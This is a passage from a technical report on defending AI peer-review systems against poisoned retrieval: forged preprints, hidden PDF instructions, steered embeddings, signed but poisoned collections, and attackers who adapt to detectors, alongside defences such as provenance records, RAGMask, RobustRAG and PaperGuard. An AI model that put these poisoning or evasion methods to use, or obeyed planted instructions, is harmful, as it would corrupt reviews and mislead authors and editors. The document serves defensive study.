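An attacker can plant a document through a single permitted source. ScholarPeer's filters keep out web pages but admit arXiv, so the attacker only has to post a preprint. Dropping arXiv would make planting much harder, because a forged paper would then have to pass a conference's review.

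A closed collection can be large. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that inspire new research, bars web search but gives its search systems a median of 190,574 papers per query. However, freezing a collection doesn't remove forgeries already in it. If the operator fills it from a preprint server, any forgeries on the server are copied too and remain until someone removes them.

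### Which dates to admit

Suppose the gearbox paper is submitted on 1 September 2026, and the AI reviewer may read only documents that display an earlier date. The four documents below are invented.

| Document | First appeared | Displayed date | Admitted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged abstract by a rival who saw the submission during review | 20 September 2026 | 20 September 2026 | No | The limit works |
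| Forged abstract prepared in advance | 10 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | Yes | The limit has no effect |
| Preprint whose author added the gearbox method on 15 September | 3 March 2026 | 3 March 2026 | Yes | The model reads text written after the submission |
| Honest earlier paper whose author fixed a typing error on 12 September | 5 May 2025 | 12 September 2026 | No | The reviewer misses real prior work |

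Giving the model the text of the latest version posted before the cut-off fixes the last two errors. This works for arXiv, which keeps numbered and dated versions, but most web pages have no public version history.

No such remedy exists for the forgery prepared in advance. Moving the cut-off back to 1 June would exclude it, along with three months of honest research, but an attacker who knew the rule would post in May. Date limits therefore protect best against rivals who learn of a paper only when it is under review. They do little against authors who plant documents to help their own submissions, because authors choose when to submit.

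Date filters on web search are also unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested them on nearly 400 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one retrieved page contained major information from after the cut-off. The causes included updated pages, panels of related content and wrong date metadata. The leaks improved a forecasting model's Brier score (a measure of error, where lower is better) from 0.24 with clean documents to 0.10 with the leakiest ones. Leakage rates may well be lower for scholarly papers, because they change less than news pages do.

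A search service that works from dated copies does much better. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, audited one and found later or undatable content in 3 of 300 research-paper search sessions. But the service did not reproduce the search ranking from the earlier date, and it slightly favoured papers that became prominent afterwards. An attacker might exploit this by posting a document before the deadline and pushing it up the ranking later.

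### Identifiers and retractions

Requiring an identifier, such as a DOI or a preprint number, lets the operator look up each document in the registry that issued the identifier. The software compares the registered title, authors and date with those of the retrieved record. This comparison catches web pages made to look like papers, and database records that no longer match the original. The requirement also excludes useful material that has no identifier, such as software documentation and many workshop papers.

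An identifier is weak evidence of a paper's quality. Preprints have identifiers, and Zenodo, a general research repository, issues DOIs for files that users upload. A forger can get a valid DOI for a deceptive paper by uploading it there.

The same lookup can check whether a paper has been retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) drew 400 papers at random from a list of retractions at least two years old. OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, contained 397 of them and flagged 392 as retracted. An operator shouldn't rely on the reviewing model to identify retracted papers. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini, now an old model, wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers and never mentioned the problem.

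Retraction checks miss new forgeries, because nobody has investigated them yet. They can also miss a retracted claim that is repeated in a later paper with no retraction notice. Of the 397 retracted papers, 53% were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. Some of those citations may have been warnings, but an attempt to check how the citing papers used the retracted work failed its own quality control.

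### What to store

The table shows a provenance record for one retrieved document, the forged abstract from June. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Acoustic detection of faults in turbine gearboxes |
| Identifier | Example preprint 0142, version 2 |
| Registry check | Title and authors match; 2 September 2026 |
| Source type | Preprint, no peer review |
| Dates | Version 1: 10 June 2026. Version 2: 28 June 2026 |
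| Cut-off applied | 1 September 2026 |
| Retraction or withdrawal | None listed on 2 September 2026 |
| Search | Query "gearbox fault detection from sound"; rank 2 of 10; 2 September 2026, 14:07 UTC |
| Corpus snapshot | 2026-09-01 |
| Text given to the model | Title and abstract, 212 words; copy stored |
| Content hash of that text | 7c1e…a09f (shortened) |
| Where the text went | Field summary 88, sentence 3; review, paragraph 2 |

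Provenance shows where a text came from, when it appeared and whether it has changed, but not whether it is true. Every entry in the record could be correct even if nobody ever recorded a gearbox. But the record makes it possible to notice that the case against a paper's novelty rests on one unrefereed preprint, posted twelve weeks before the submission.

A content hash is a short string that a program computes from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different string. The operator can compare hashes to check whether a document has changed since the review, but can't recover the text from the hash, so they need to keep both.

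The last field matters most for systems that summarize what they retrieve. *MemLineage* (2026), a study of stored memory for AI agents, points out that a signature on an entry identifies who signed it but not what the entry was derived from. A stored summary of a research field therefore needs a list of the documents behind it. Without one, an operator who deletes a forged preprint may leave its claim in the summary.

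Keeping 30 two-kilobyte abstracts for each paper at a conference the size of AAAI-26 would take only about 1.4 gigabytes. Protecting confidentiality is harder. Search queries reveal what an unpublished paper is about, so the log needs the same protection as the manuscripts. AAAI's contract also barred its vendor from storing or logging any data. This protects authors, but an operator with similar terms must keep its own records, because the vendor will have none to supply after an incident.

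#### Snapshots of the whole corpus

An operator who logs the search results can rerun the review on the same documents. The operator needs a fixed copy of the corpus to rerun the search itself, for example with one document removed. AAAI promised not to update its review algorithm during the cycle, but a live search can return different papers from one day to the next even if the algorithm stays the same.

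*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) gives an example of how much a live database can change. It ranks research topics using a frozen copy of almost 40 million records from PubMed, the biomedical index. Updates issued by early October 2026 revised about 1.3 million records and changed the publication dates of 18,474 of them. A rerun with the updates produced the same top twenty topics, but eight of them changed places. A small reordering like this can change which papers an AI reviewer sees if it reads only the top few results.

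The snapshot needs a manifest, a file that lists its contents and the rules for selecting them. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes one that fixes the scope, search queries, size limits and cut-off date, with a new corpus identifier whenever the scope changes. An operator who relies on Google can't take a snapshot of the whole corpus and can only store the search results. Semantic Scholar publishes dated bulk copies of its records, so an operator can search a saved copy instead of the live service.

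### Signed collections

An operator who obtains a collection from someone else can ask for a digital signature, which shows that the files came from the holder of a particular key and have not changed since they were signed. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested signed collections on a small offline computer running language models. Both work for a company that sells software in this area.

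The system was tested with nine invalid updates. Checking only the signature and file hashes stopped three, including one with a modified passage, but let through the other six, which included an expired collection, an older version and an update signed with a revoked key. A fuller check that also covered version numbers, expiry dates, revoked keys and compatibility stopped all nine in under five milliseconds.

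They then used a valid key to sign a collection of 950 genuine passages and 150 poisoned ones, and it passed every check. On 30 questions that the model had previously answered correctly, it now answered none correctly. It gave the attacker's answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and got one wrong in another way. The amount of poison was large, but a smaller amount would also have passed, because neither check examines whether the passages are true.

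A signature can also fail to protect the search itself. Suppliers often ship ready-made embeddings with the text, and a dishonest supplier could pair harmless text with embeddings that make it rank first for chosen queries. In *Signed but Steerable* (2026), Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied operators who recompute the embeddings and accept small differences. If the operator accepts any cosine above a tolerance τ, the attacker can rotate an embedding by an angle of up to arccos τ. The attack succeeds when

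*m*(*q*) < arccos τ

where *m*(*q*) is the gap between the query's angle to the correct document and its angle to the nearest competitor. Suppose these angles are 40° and 43°, so the gap is 3°. A tolerance of 0.998 sounds strict but allows a rotation of about 3.6°, enough to put the competitor first.

In their tests, a tolerance loose enough to allow for the normal differences between a full-precision embedding model and a compressed one left 98% to 100% of queries exposed. An operator can avoid the problem by discarding the supplied embeddings and computing new ones from the text. Recomputing took 29 minutes for 950 passages on their small computer and should take far less on a server.

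### NoveltyScope, a closed design

NoveltyScope (Tian and Liang, 2026) is a prototype that combines a closed collection with a check on quotations. It extracts a paper's main task and up to two claimed contributions, then searches 1,167 stored records by keyword and by embedding. Each record holds an identifier, title, abstract, retrieval source and link to the full text.

A language model compares each contribution with the papers found. If it judges that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty, it must quote matching passages from both papers. The system looks for these quotations in its stored copies. If it can't find one, the system keeps the point as a qualified remark, not as decisive evidence. Four model roles then debate the evidence to reach a novelty score from 1 to 5.

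Outsiders can't add to the collection through a web page or a new preprint, which closes most of the routes for planted literature. The quotation check guards against a model that invents or misquotes evidence, but a genuine quotation from a forged paper would pass it. The scoring instructions also tell the model not to treat a lack of search results as evidence of novelty, so an attacker who crowded out the real prior work would gain less, at least if the model followed this instruction.

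This protection reduces the design's coverage. The search covers only titles and abstracts, so it can miss a method that an earlier paper describes in its body. It also has no filter for the submission date, so a later paper could count against an earlier one. Four records are dated 2024, although the test papers were submitted to ICLR 2022 and 2023.

Tian and Liang tested the scores on 50 papers, ten at each novelty level, but did not test poisoning. The average error was between 1.16 and 1.48 points, depending on the model and the number of roles, compared with 1.68 for a simple similarity method. Scoring every paper 3 would give an average error of (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.2, and three of the four configurations did worse. The paired quotations, which a human reviewer can check, are probably more useful than the score.

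### Weighting sources instead of excluding them

A softer approach is to admit every source but rank the less reliable ones lower. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a weight for its type of source:

score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) × λ(*s*)

They set λ by hand to 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Their test used ten queries and 120 health documents, ten of which contained planted false claims.

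The weights raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%, but barely reduced the number of planted ones, from 16 of the 50 places to 14. The number of planted documents halved for four queries, stayed the same for four and doubled for two. This is a poor result given that the test conditions were favourable, with every planted document correctly labelled as low-reliability. If the forged gearbox abstract, which had a similarity of 0.84, were falsely labelled as high-reliability, it would score 0.84 × 0.95 = 0.80 instead of 0.84 × 0.30 = 0.25.

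The formula can also rank honest work too low. Their list has no category for preprints, so a preprint would presumably count as unknown. A genuine preprint with a similarity of 0.81 would then score 0.28, below the 0.29 of a journal article with a similarity of only 0.31. An operator could narrow the range of weights, but in their tests this improved relevance much less.

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) used a document's search rank as the measure of its reliability. One version of their method draws 20 random pairs from 50 documents, favouring those near the top. It gets an answer from each pair and removes answers that conflict with the largest consistent group. They placed a malicious instruction in one document and varied that document's rank. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Natural Questions.

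| Method | No attack | Attack in document 1 | Attack in document 25 | Attack in document 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 65% | 30% | 55% | 49% |
| Weighted sampling | 69% | 61% | 67% | 69% |

The method helps at every rank, though some of the gain must come from removing conflicting answers. Its perfect result at rank 50 is less impressive because the system is protected there mostly by not reading the document. With the weights used, the first document fills about four of the 40 sampled places, while the last one appears at all in fewer than one question in 40.

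A high search rank is a poor sign of reliability when the ranking measures only similarity, because a forged abstract written to match the submission will probably appear near the top. Web search engines whose developers have spent years fighting manipulation produce rankings that are a reasonable sign of reliability.

Other systems try to estimate reliability from a source's record. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024), an early example, weights each source's vote by its estimated reliability. In scholarly publishing, new authors have little record to judge, so such a system would have to guess their reliability. None of these experiments measured how weighting affects a paper's review, or weighted papers by venue or citations.

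### How strict to be

A strict list of permitted sources blocks the easiest attacks before any model reads the material. Anyone can publish a web page anonymously, while a paper in a known venue takes months to publish and puts its authors' reputations at risk. A short list is also easier to audit, and a closed collection makes reviews repeatable. These benefits don't depend on a model's ability to spot a forgery, which is the weakest part of most other defences.

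The argument against excluding preprints is that a reviewer needs the newest work, which in fast-moving fields appears first as preprints. Goyal and colleagues built ScholarPeer to look for preprints, while AAAI-26 told its model to disregard them. A reviewer that ignores preprints may praise an idea as new months after someone else posted it. Dishonest authors can exploit this without planting anything, by taking an idea from a preprint and submitting it to a venue whose AI reviewer ignores preprints.

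Ranking sources by venue or citations also raises a fairness problem, because new papers have no citations and researchers outside well-known groups publish less often in leading venues. If an AI reviewer mostly retrieves famous work, it will tell authors to compare with it, which adds to that work's citations and raises its rank further. Wang and colleagues note that reviewers grounded in retrieved literature inherit its gaps in coverage. The models they tested also favoured prestigious institutions, so both the search and the model could bias the review towards prestige. The size of the search's effect is unknown.

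For most venues, a scholarly index that includes preprints seems the better choice, as long as the system reads the version of each document from before the cut-off and stores a record of it. The review can then give the source type and date beside every claim about earlier work, so a human reviewer can see which claims rest on a recent preprint and open it. A closed collection suits audits, experiments, and fields where little important work appears outside a few journals.

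Before adopting a strict list of sources, an operator can test how much relevant prior work it would exclude. The operator collects past submissions for which human reviewers identified specific earlier papers, runs the search under each candidate list, and counts how many of those papers it returns. If excluding preprints loses 3 of 100 known papers, the restriction is probably worthwhile, but if it loses 30, the reviewer will miss far more real prior work than forgers are likely to plant.

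## Filtering retrieved text and limiting any one document's influence

A list of permitted sources doesn't stop a forged preprint that comes from one of them. The operator can still filter the retrieved text before it reaches the model, or limit the effect of any one document. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, groups the defences by stage: retrieval, reranking, generation and tracing an attack afterwards. Filters mostly catch odd wording and embedded commands. Combining separate judgements also limits the damage from false content, but it works badly for assessing novelty, because a single earlier paper can be enough to show that an idea isn't new.

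### Before the search

Hidden instructions are in a PDF's character codes but not visible on the page, so software can look for them by comparing the extracted text with the results of character recognition on an image of each page. A sentence that appears only in the extracted text is suspect. This check should catch white text, tiny text and altered fonts, regardless of the instruction's content.

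Comparing a PDF's extracted text with the text recognized from its page images will raise false alarms, because character recognition garbles formulas and some PDFs contain hidden image descriptions for blind readers. An operator could ignore short mismatches and have a person look at any unmatched run of, say, eight words or more. The check may still miss almost-white letters. Its error rates on real submissions appear to be unpublished, so an operator should measure them on a few hundred old papers first.

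Removing duplicates limits how many places in the search results one attacker can fill. Software finds exact copies by comparing hashes and near copies by comparing embeddings. When it merges a preprint with its journal version, it should keep the earlier date, which decides priority. Removing duplicates could miss texts like the five that PoisonedRAG planted for each question, because a language model can word one claim in five different ways. Attacks such as CorruptRAG and PURPOSE need only one document, so removing duplicates does nothing against them.

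### RAGPart and RAGMask

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) proposes two defences that act during the search. Both target documents that rank high because of a small amount of added text, such as a pasted copy of the query.

RAGPart dilutes the added text:

1. The operator splits every document in the corpus into *N* fragments and computes an embedding for each.
2. For every possible set of *k* fragments, the operator averages the embeddings. With *N* = 5 and *k* = 3, each document gets ten averages.
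3. The system runs the search ten times, once for each set, and notes the top documents each time.
4. It keeps the documents that appear in the most lists.

Suppose a document is split into five fragments, and the average of any three ranks high only if at least two of them contain added text. If the added text fills two fragments, three of the ten possible sets include both, so the document usually loses the vote. If it fills three fragments, seven sets include at least two of them, and the document can win.

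RAGMask looks for the added text and deletes it:

1. The system retrieves more documents than it needs, for example 20 for a final list of ten.
2. It hides a short run of words in a document, recomputes the similarity to the query, and repeats this for every run.
3. If hiding a run lowers the similarity by more than a set tolerance δ, the system deletes that run.
4. It ranks the cleaned documents again and keeps the top ten.

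An unrelated page might score 0.84 because someone pasted the submission's title into it. If the score falls to 0.52 without the title, RAGMask removes the title and the page drops out of the list.

Pathmanathan and colleagues altered documents that were irrelevant to a question so that the search would return them. In AdvRAGgen, their hardest attack, a trained language model rewrote the document in fluent prose. The table gives results for Natural Questions with four retrievers, the models that compute the embeddings.

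| Retriever | Altered document retrieved: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask | Relevant document retrieved, no attack: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 91% | 6% | 8% | 78% | 54% | 69% |
| ANCE | 79% | 3% | 8% | 55% | 18% | 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 81% | 7% | 4% | 94% | 76% | 80% |
| GTE Large | 70% | 5% | 7% | 69% | 49% | 59% |

The protection is strong, but the abstract's claim that the defences preserve usefulness is hard to accept. Even with no attack, RAGPart raised the share of questions for which the search found no relevant document by about 25 percentage points, and RAGMask raised it by about 13. The RAGMask results also come from different settings, because it hid runs of ten tokens (word pieces) in the attack tests but one token in the tests without an attack.

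A separate test on financial questions measured attack success and retrieval quality at the same settings. With δ at 0.01, RAGMask cut AdvRAGgen's success rate from 95% to 7%, and the share of questions with a relevant result fell from 74% to 66%. With δ at 0.05, that share was 73%, but the attack succeeded 28% of the time.

Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can stop a false document that is on topic, such as a page that puts Mount Everest in Spain. A forged abstract on gearbox sounds is the same kind of document, because all of it matches the query and it contains no pasted-in string of text to remove. These defences suit an operator who worries about keyword-stuffed pages and runs its own search. RAGPart requires control of the corpus embeddings. RAGMask can also clean the results of an outside search, but checking twenty 250-token abstracts ten tokens at a time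 takes 500 small computations per query.

### Filters for odd wording

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁ … *wᵢ*₋₁))

where *p* is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. A perplexity filter discards documents above a threshold, on the theory that machine-optimised text looks like gibberish.

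Some planted text has unusually high perplexity, meaning that a language model finds it hard to predict. Using GPT-2, an old and small model, Pathmanathan and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 143 for untouched documents. On Natural Questions, tokens chosen by an optimisation program raised the average to as much as 12,021. But documents with the question pasted in averaged 119, and AdvRAGgen's rewritten documents averaged 74. Because these fluent attacks scored lower than the untouched documents, a threshold low enough to catch them would discard most of the corpus. Untouched scientific text probably scores higher still because of its formulas and rare terms.

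RevPRAG, a detector from 2024, was trained to recognise poisoned answers from the activations of the model that wrote them, which are the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer. Commercial services rarely expose activations, so an operator who rents a model usually can't use this method directly. A newer method, RAGSentinel, avoids this problem by using the activations of a separate open model.

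### PaperGuard's detector

Zhao and colleagues built PaperGuard's detector to find instructions to the reviewer in papers too long to check as a whole. It splits the paper into passages and figures and computes an embedding for each. It then retrieves the passages most similar to each attack in a reference list, and a language model judges whether each passage gives an instruction or only discusses such attacks. The detector flags the paper if the model confirms at least one instruction.

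The table compares the detector with a simpler method, in which a language model reads the whole paper and looks for manipulation. Recall is the share of attacked papers that a method flags, and a false positive is a clean paper that it flags.

| Test | Detector: recall | Detector: false positives | Model reading the whole paper: recall | Model reading the whole paper: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
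| Inserted instructions, some of them unlike any in the list | 93% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 17 real preprints with hidden instructions | 100% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Ten newly worded instructions | 100% | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Computer-optimised strings | 95% | 2% | 75% | 8% |
| 30 clean papers about attacks on AI | none to find | 0% | none to find | 0% |

A general content-moderation service caught at most 1% of the attacks in any of these tests.

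The detector does well throughout, but the simpler method looks useless in the first row and quite good in the third. The simpler method flags every clean paper in one test and none in another, so something about it must have changed, perhaps its instructions or the model behind it. Operators should therefore be cautious about the detector's large advantage in the first row. For attacked figures, the detector's recall was 90%. The published false-positive rate for figures is 0.10, which could mean 0.1% or 10% because the table mixes fractions and percentages.

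False positives matter a lot at conference scale. Suppose 1% of the 22,977 papers at AAAI-26 had contained a hidden instruction. A detector with full recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag all 230 of them and about 1,137 papers without one, so only about one flag in six would be correct. The zero false positives out of 30 in the last row don't rule out a 5% rate, because even a detector with a 10% rate would produce none in 30 papers about 4% of the time. A person should therefore check each flagged file before any decision to reject the paper.

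The detector can also scan retrieved abstracts, which are short and cheap to check, though Zhao and colleagues tested it only on submissions.

### Telling the model what is data

An operator can put markers around each retrieved document and instruct the model to treat everything inside them as material to assess. The markers help only if an attacker can't forge them. Collu and colleagues forged the markers that delimit a user's message, so the software should remove anything that resembles a marker from every document and ideally use a new random string as the marker for each review.

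A general warning seems to achieve little. Zhao and colleagues warned three models that the paper might contain hidden instructions and told them to ignore any they found. The attack success rate stayed at 95% for Qwen3 8B, fell from 95% to 90% for Gemma 3 27B and fell from 72% to 68% for GPT-4o. With 200 samples, changes that small could be due to chance. The warning also lowered the scores of clean papers by 2.8 to 4.1 points. If those are totals over the study's eight ratings, each rating fell by about a third to half a point, which is as large as the biggest shift in the field-summary experiment. In that case, the warning harmed honest authors about as much as a slanted summary might.

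Developers can also train the model on many examples in which a document contains a command, rewarding answers that carry out the user's task and ignore the command. This training may explain GPT-5.4's resistance to hidden instructions, although developers don't publish enough about training to confirm it. An operator can't add this training to a rented model but can test several models and choose one that resists such commands.

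A stricter separation gives the model that writes the review only a form, never the raw document. A second model fills in the form for each document, with fields for the method, the data, the main result and the date. The form has no field for commands, though the second model might still obey one in the document and enter something false. It would also copy a false result from an otherwise ordinary abstract into the form.

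### Why slanted summaries get through

Each filter described so far looks for a mark that an attack leaves in the text. A slanted summary like those in the field-summary experiment may leave none. It is visible, on topic, and as fluent as any other abstract. It gives the model no commands and needn't contradict any facts in the other documents.

A detector for slant would have to decide how promising a field is, which experts dispute. It would also flag honest critical surveys. An operator will probably do better by weakening the tone of all retrieved text. The operator can tell the model that condenses the search results to report methods, data and results with a source for each, and to leave out words such as "exciting" and "stagnant". The paired test can then show whether the gap between favourable and unfavourable summaries has narrowed. Weakening the tone won't correct a summary that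 is slanted by its choice of facts, so the operator also needs to limit how much any one source can contribute.

### Answering from each document separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, or small group of passages, without seeing the others, and RobustRAG then combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the answer that draws on it.

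Multiple-choice questions are the simplest example of how the combination works. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, including one planted by an attacker that pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine passage. If six of the nine remaining genuine passages lead the model to answer A and three lead it to answer B, then B gets at most four votes and A wins, whatever the planted passage contains. In general, planted passages can't change the answer if the winner's lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones.

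Free text is harder to count, because the same answer can be worded as "Everest" or "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages again. A second version combines the model's probabilities for each next word.

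#### What the guarantee covers

RobustRAG guarantees that the answer to a given question scores at least τ, however the attacker writes and ranks up to *k*′ planted passages, even with full knowledge of the defence. When answers are marked only right or wrong, τ is 1 if a right answer is guaranteed and 0 if it isn't. With ten passages, one of them planted, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a right answer to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of open questions, using two models with 7 billion parameters. When they tested attacks on the open questions, undefended systems gave the attacker's answer 37% to 97% of the time, and RobustRAG gave it 3% to 15%.

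The guarantee has conditions that matter for peer review:

- Useful genuine passages must outnumber planted ones. When five of the ten passages were planted, the guaranteed accuracy was zero.
- A single passage, or a small group, must contain enough to answer the question. Pathmanathan and colleagues call this impractical for many real systems.
- Computing the guarantee requires the correct answer and a set of clean passages. An operator can therefore report a guaranteed rate for a test set but can't certify a particular live review.

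*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the second condition makes a clear difference. On HotpotQA's multi-document questions without an attack, RobustRAG answered only 55% to 57% correctly, compared with 71% to 76% for undefended systems. With one PoisonedRAG document present, it still gave the attacker's answer 23% to 34% of the time. A reviewer often has to combine sources too, for example when one earlier paper describes a method and another applies it to the same machines.

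#### Later versions

Shen and colleagues use weighted sampling to extend the approach to long lists of documents, with a guarantee that holds with high probability rather than certainty. *PRA-RAG* (2026) criticises RobustRAG for the amount of computation it needs and the difficulty of combining free text, and proposes another aggregation method with a proof of robustness.

RAGSentinel filters retrieved documents by how well they agree with each other, before the main model reads any of them. A small open model reads the question alone and then with each document, and the system records how each document changes the model's internal state. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds the geometric median of what remains. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the others, and the system uses it because a minority of extreme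 values can't move it far. The system then drops documents far from the median and passes at most half of the retrieved documents to the main model.

With one planted document among ten, attacks succeeded on 3% to 11% of questions, compared with 24% to 65% without a defence. Quan and colleagues also prove that the filter removes every planted document if fewer than half are planted, the genuine ones are similar enough to one another, and the planted ones differ enough from them. They don't claim that every false document differs in this way. In the tests, protection weakened as the number of planted documents rose. When four or more of the ten were planted, the attacker's answer became more common than the right one.

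The filter also reduces accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B answered 76% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no defence or attack, but 61% with the filter. On Natural Questions, an answer took about 1 second on average with RAGSentinel, 3.2 seconds with RobustRAG and half a second without either.

#### Means and medians in a review

A system that scores papers can use the same idea by scoring the paper nine times, each time with a different retrieved document, and combining the scores. Suppose the nine scores are 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7, so the mean and median are both 6. The table shows what happens if planted documents change the lowest scores to 10s.

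| Planted documents | Scores in order | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 6.00 | 6 |
| 2 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 10, 10 | 7.11 | 6 |
| 3 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 10, 10, 10 | 7.56 | 7 |
| 4 | 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 8.00 | 7 |
| 5 | 6, 6, 7, 7, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 8.44 | 10 |

Two planted documents out of nine raise the mean score by more than a point but don't change the median. Three or four can move the median only as far as a score that some genuine document produced. An attacker who controls five can set the median to any score.

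The median doesn't protect against an instruction hidden in the submission, because the submission is in all nine inputs. It also doesn't help if every run includes the same slanted field summary, so the system has to separate the documents before it summarizes them.

Processing each retrieved abstract separately adds more computation in peer review than the question-answering tests suggest. In those tests, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an undefended system, partly because each separate input was short. In a review, every separate run includes the whole paper. For a paper of 12,000 tokens and nine abstracts of 300 tokens each, a single run processes 14,700 tokens, while nine separate runs process 110,700, about 7.5 times as many. Some services charge less for repeated text, and an operator could shorten the separate runs by including only the submission's abstract.

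### One earlier paper can be enough

Voting suits questions where each document provides a little evidence, such as whether a field is active. It is poorly suited to judging novelty, because a claim that nobody has detected gearbox faults from sound is false if even one earlier paper did so, no matter how many others did not.

Suppose the system retrieves ten documents and compares the gearbox submission with each one. Nine describe other methods, but the tenth is a genuine 2024 paper describing the same method as the submission. The submission would be judged new by a majority vote of nine to one, and a median of ten novelty scores would also ignore the decisive paper. RAGSentinel might drop that paper before the model reads it because it would stand out from the rest, although Quan and colleagues tested only factual questions. RobustRAG requires useful genuine passages to outnumber planted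 ones, which could easily fail here because there may be only one useful passage.

The opposite rule, that any one document can defeat the claim, gives a forger exactly what they need.

| Rule for rejecting a novelty claim | One genuine earlier paper among ten | One forged paper among ten |
|---|---|---|
| Most documents must show the same work | The system misses it | The system ignores it |
| Any document is enough | The system finds it | The forgery succeeds |
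| Any document is enough once it passes checks | The system finds it, if its record is complete | The forgery succeeds only if it passes |

The third rule is the best choice for a reviewing system. It lets a single document count fully, but only after the system has checked that document in three respects:

1. Existence. The identifier leads to a registered record whose title and authors match the retrieved text.
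2. Date. The version that describes the method appeared before the submission.
3. Content. The full text, and not only the abstract, describes the same method. The system backs this with quotations from both papers, checked as in NoveltyScope.

The first two checks use the provenance record. The third makes forgery harder, because a full paper has to include details that a 200-word abstract can omit, such as which gearboxes the authors recorded, how they placed the microphones and what went wrong. For a supposedly stronger competing method, the system should also check the reported result against the original paper.

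Only documents that would change the verdict need these checks, so each submission will usually have few to check. A genuine document may fail because it is a workshop paper with no identifier or because the publisher blocks access to the full text. In such cases the review can include a question about the document for the human reviewers without lowering the novelty score.

A patient forger can still pass all three checks, because language models make it easy to write a plausible full paper. If an objection to a paper's novelty rests on one recent preprint that no journal has reviewed, a specialist should read that preprint before the objection affects a decision.

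### Attackers who know the defence

Most detection rates come from tests where the attacker wasn't trying to avoid detection. *Give a Positive Review Only*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop study, tested an adaptive attacker in peer review. One attack used a fixed hidden instruction, and another repeatedly refined the instruction against a simulated reviewer. Both often got full marks from leading models. A simple detector substantially reduced their success, but an attacker who adapted to it partly evaded it.

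PaperGuard's results with newly worded instructions are encouraging, but Zhao and colleagues wrote ten variants and tested each without revising it to evade the detector. A real attacker could run the detector privately and submit a wording that it didn't flag. To estimate this risk, an operator can give the complete defence to a few colleagues, let them revise their attacks for a fixed number of attempts, and report how often they succeed by the end.

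Quan and colleagues tested attackers who knew the method, generated several candidate documents and chose those most likely to evade one part of the filter. Attack success rose only slightly, for example from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA. But these attackers couldn't query the small model that does the filtering, and Quan and colleagues leave that stronger attack as an open problem. Anyone can download their default filtering model, so an attacker might guess it and test documents against it. An operator should at least keep the choice of model secret.

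Defences that resolve conflicts between documents work much better against some attacks than others. In tests by Quan and colleagues, PoisonedRAG succeeded against AstuteRAG on between 10% and 23% of questions with three small models. In another study, which used the larger Llama 3.3 70B, PURPOSE succeeded against the same defence on at least 69% of questions. The two studies used different models and definitions of success, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the wide gap suggests that testing against the older PoisonedRAG made the defence look safer than it was. GPT-5.2 did much better against PURPOSE, which suggests that a stronger model can make up for some of the defence's weakness. A stronger model would probably help less with false prior art, which seldom contradicts anything in the literature.

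## Investigating a review that may have been manipulated

Some planted documents will get past every filter. The operator will probably learn of them from an author who disputes a review or an editor who notices an odd score. The operator can then remove documents from the reviewer's context and see whether the review changes. This test takes fairly little effort, but it only shows that a document influenced the review. The operator needs other evidence to establish that the document is false or that a particular person planted it.

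### The procedure

1. Save everything before contacting anyone, because whoever posted a document may change or withdraw it. The operator needs the submitted file, the instructions, the retrieved text in its original order, any summaries, the model version and settings, and the review.
2. Check the submitted file for hidden instructions, which stay in the context however many retrieved documents the operator removes.
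3. Rerun the review many times with nothing changed, to learn how much the score varies by itself.
4. Remove one retrieved document at a time and rerun.
5. Remove documents in groups, starting with those that make the same claim or share an author.
6. Read the documents whose removal moves the score, and check their existence, dates and content.
7. Ask a specialist to judge the paper without the documents that fail those checks, and without seeing the AI review.

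The saved file has to be the exact one the reviewer read. In the case Retraction Watch described, the preprint had an instruction in a figure and the journal version did not, so an investigator with only the journal version would have found nothing. The model version matters as much. If the provider has retired the model, reruns on its successor are weaker evidence about the original review because the successor may respond differently.

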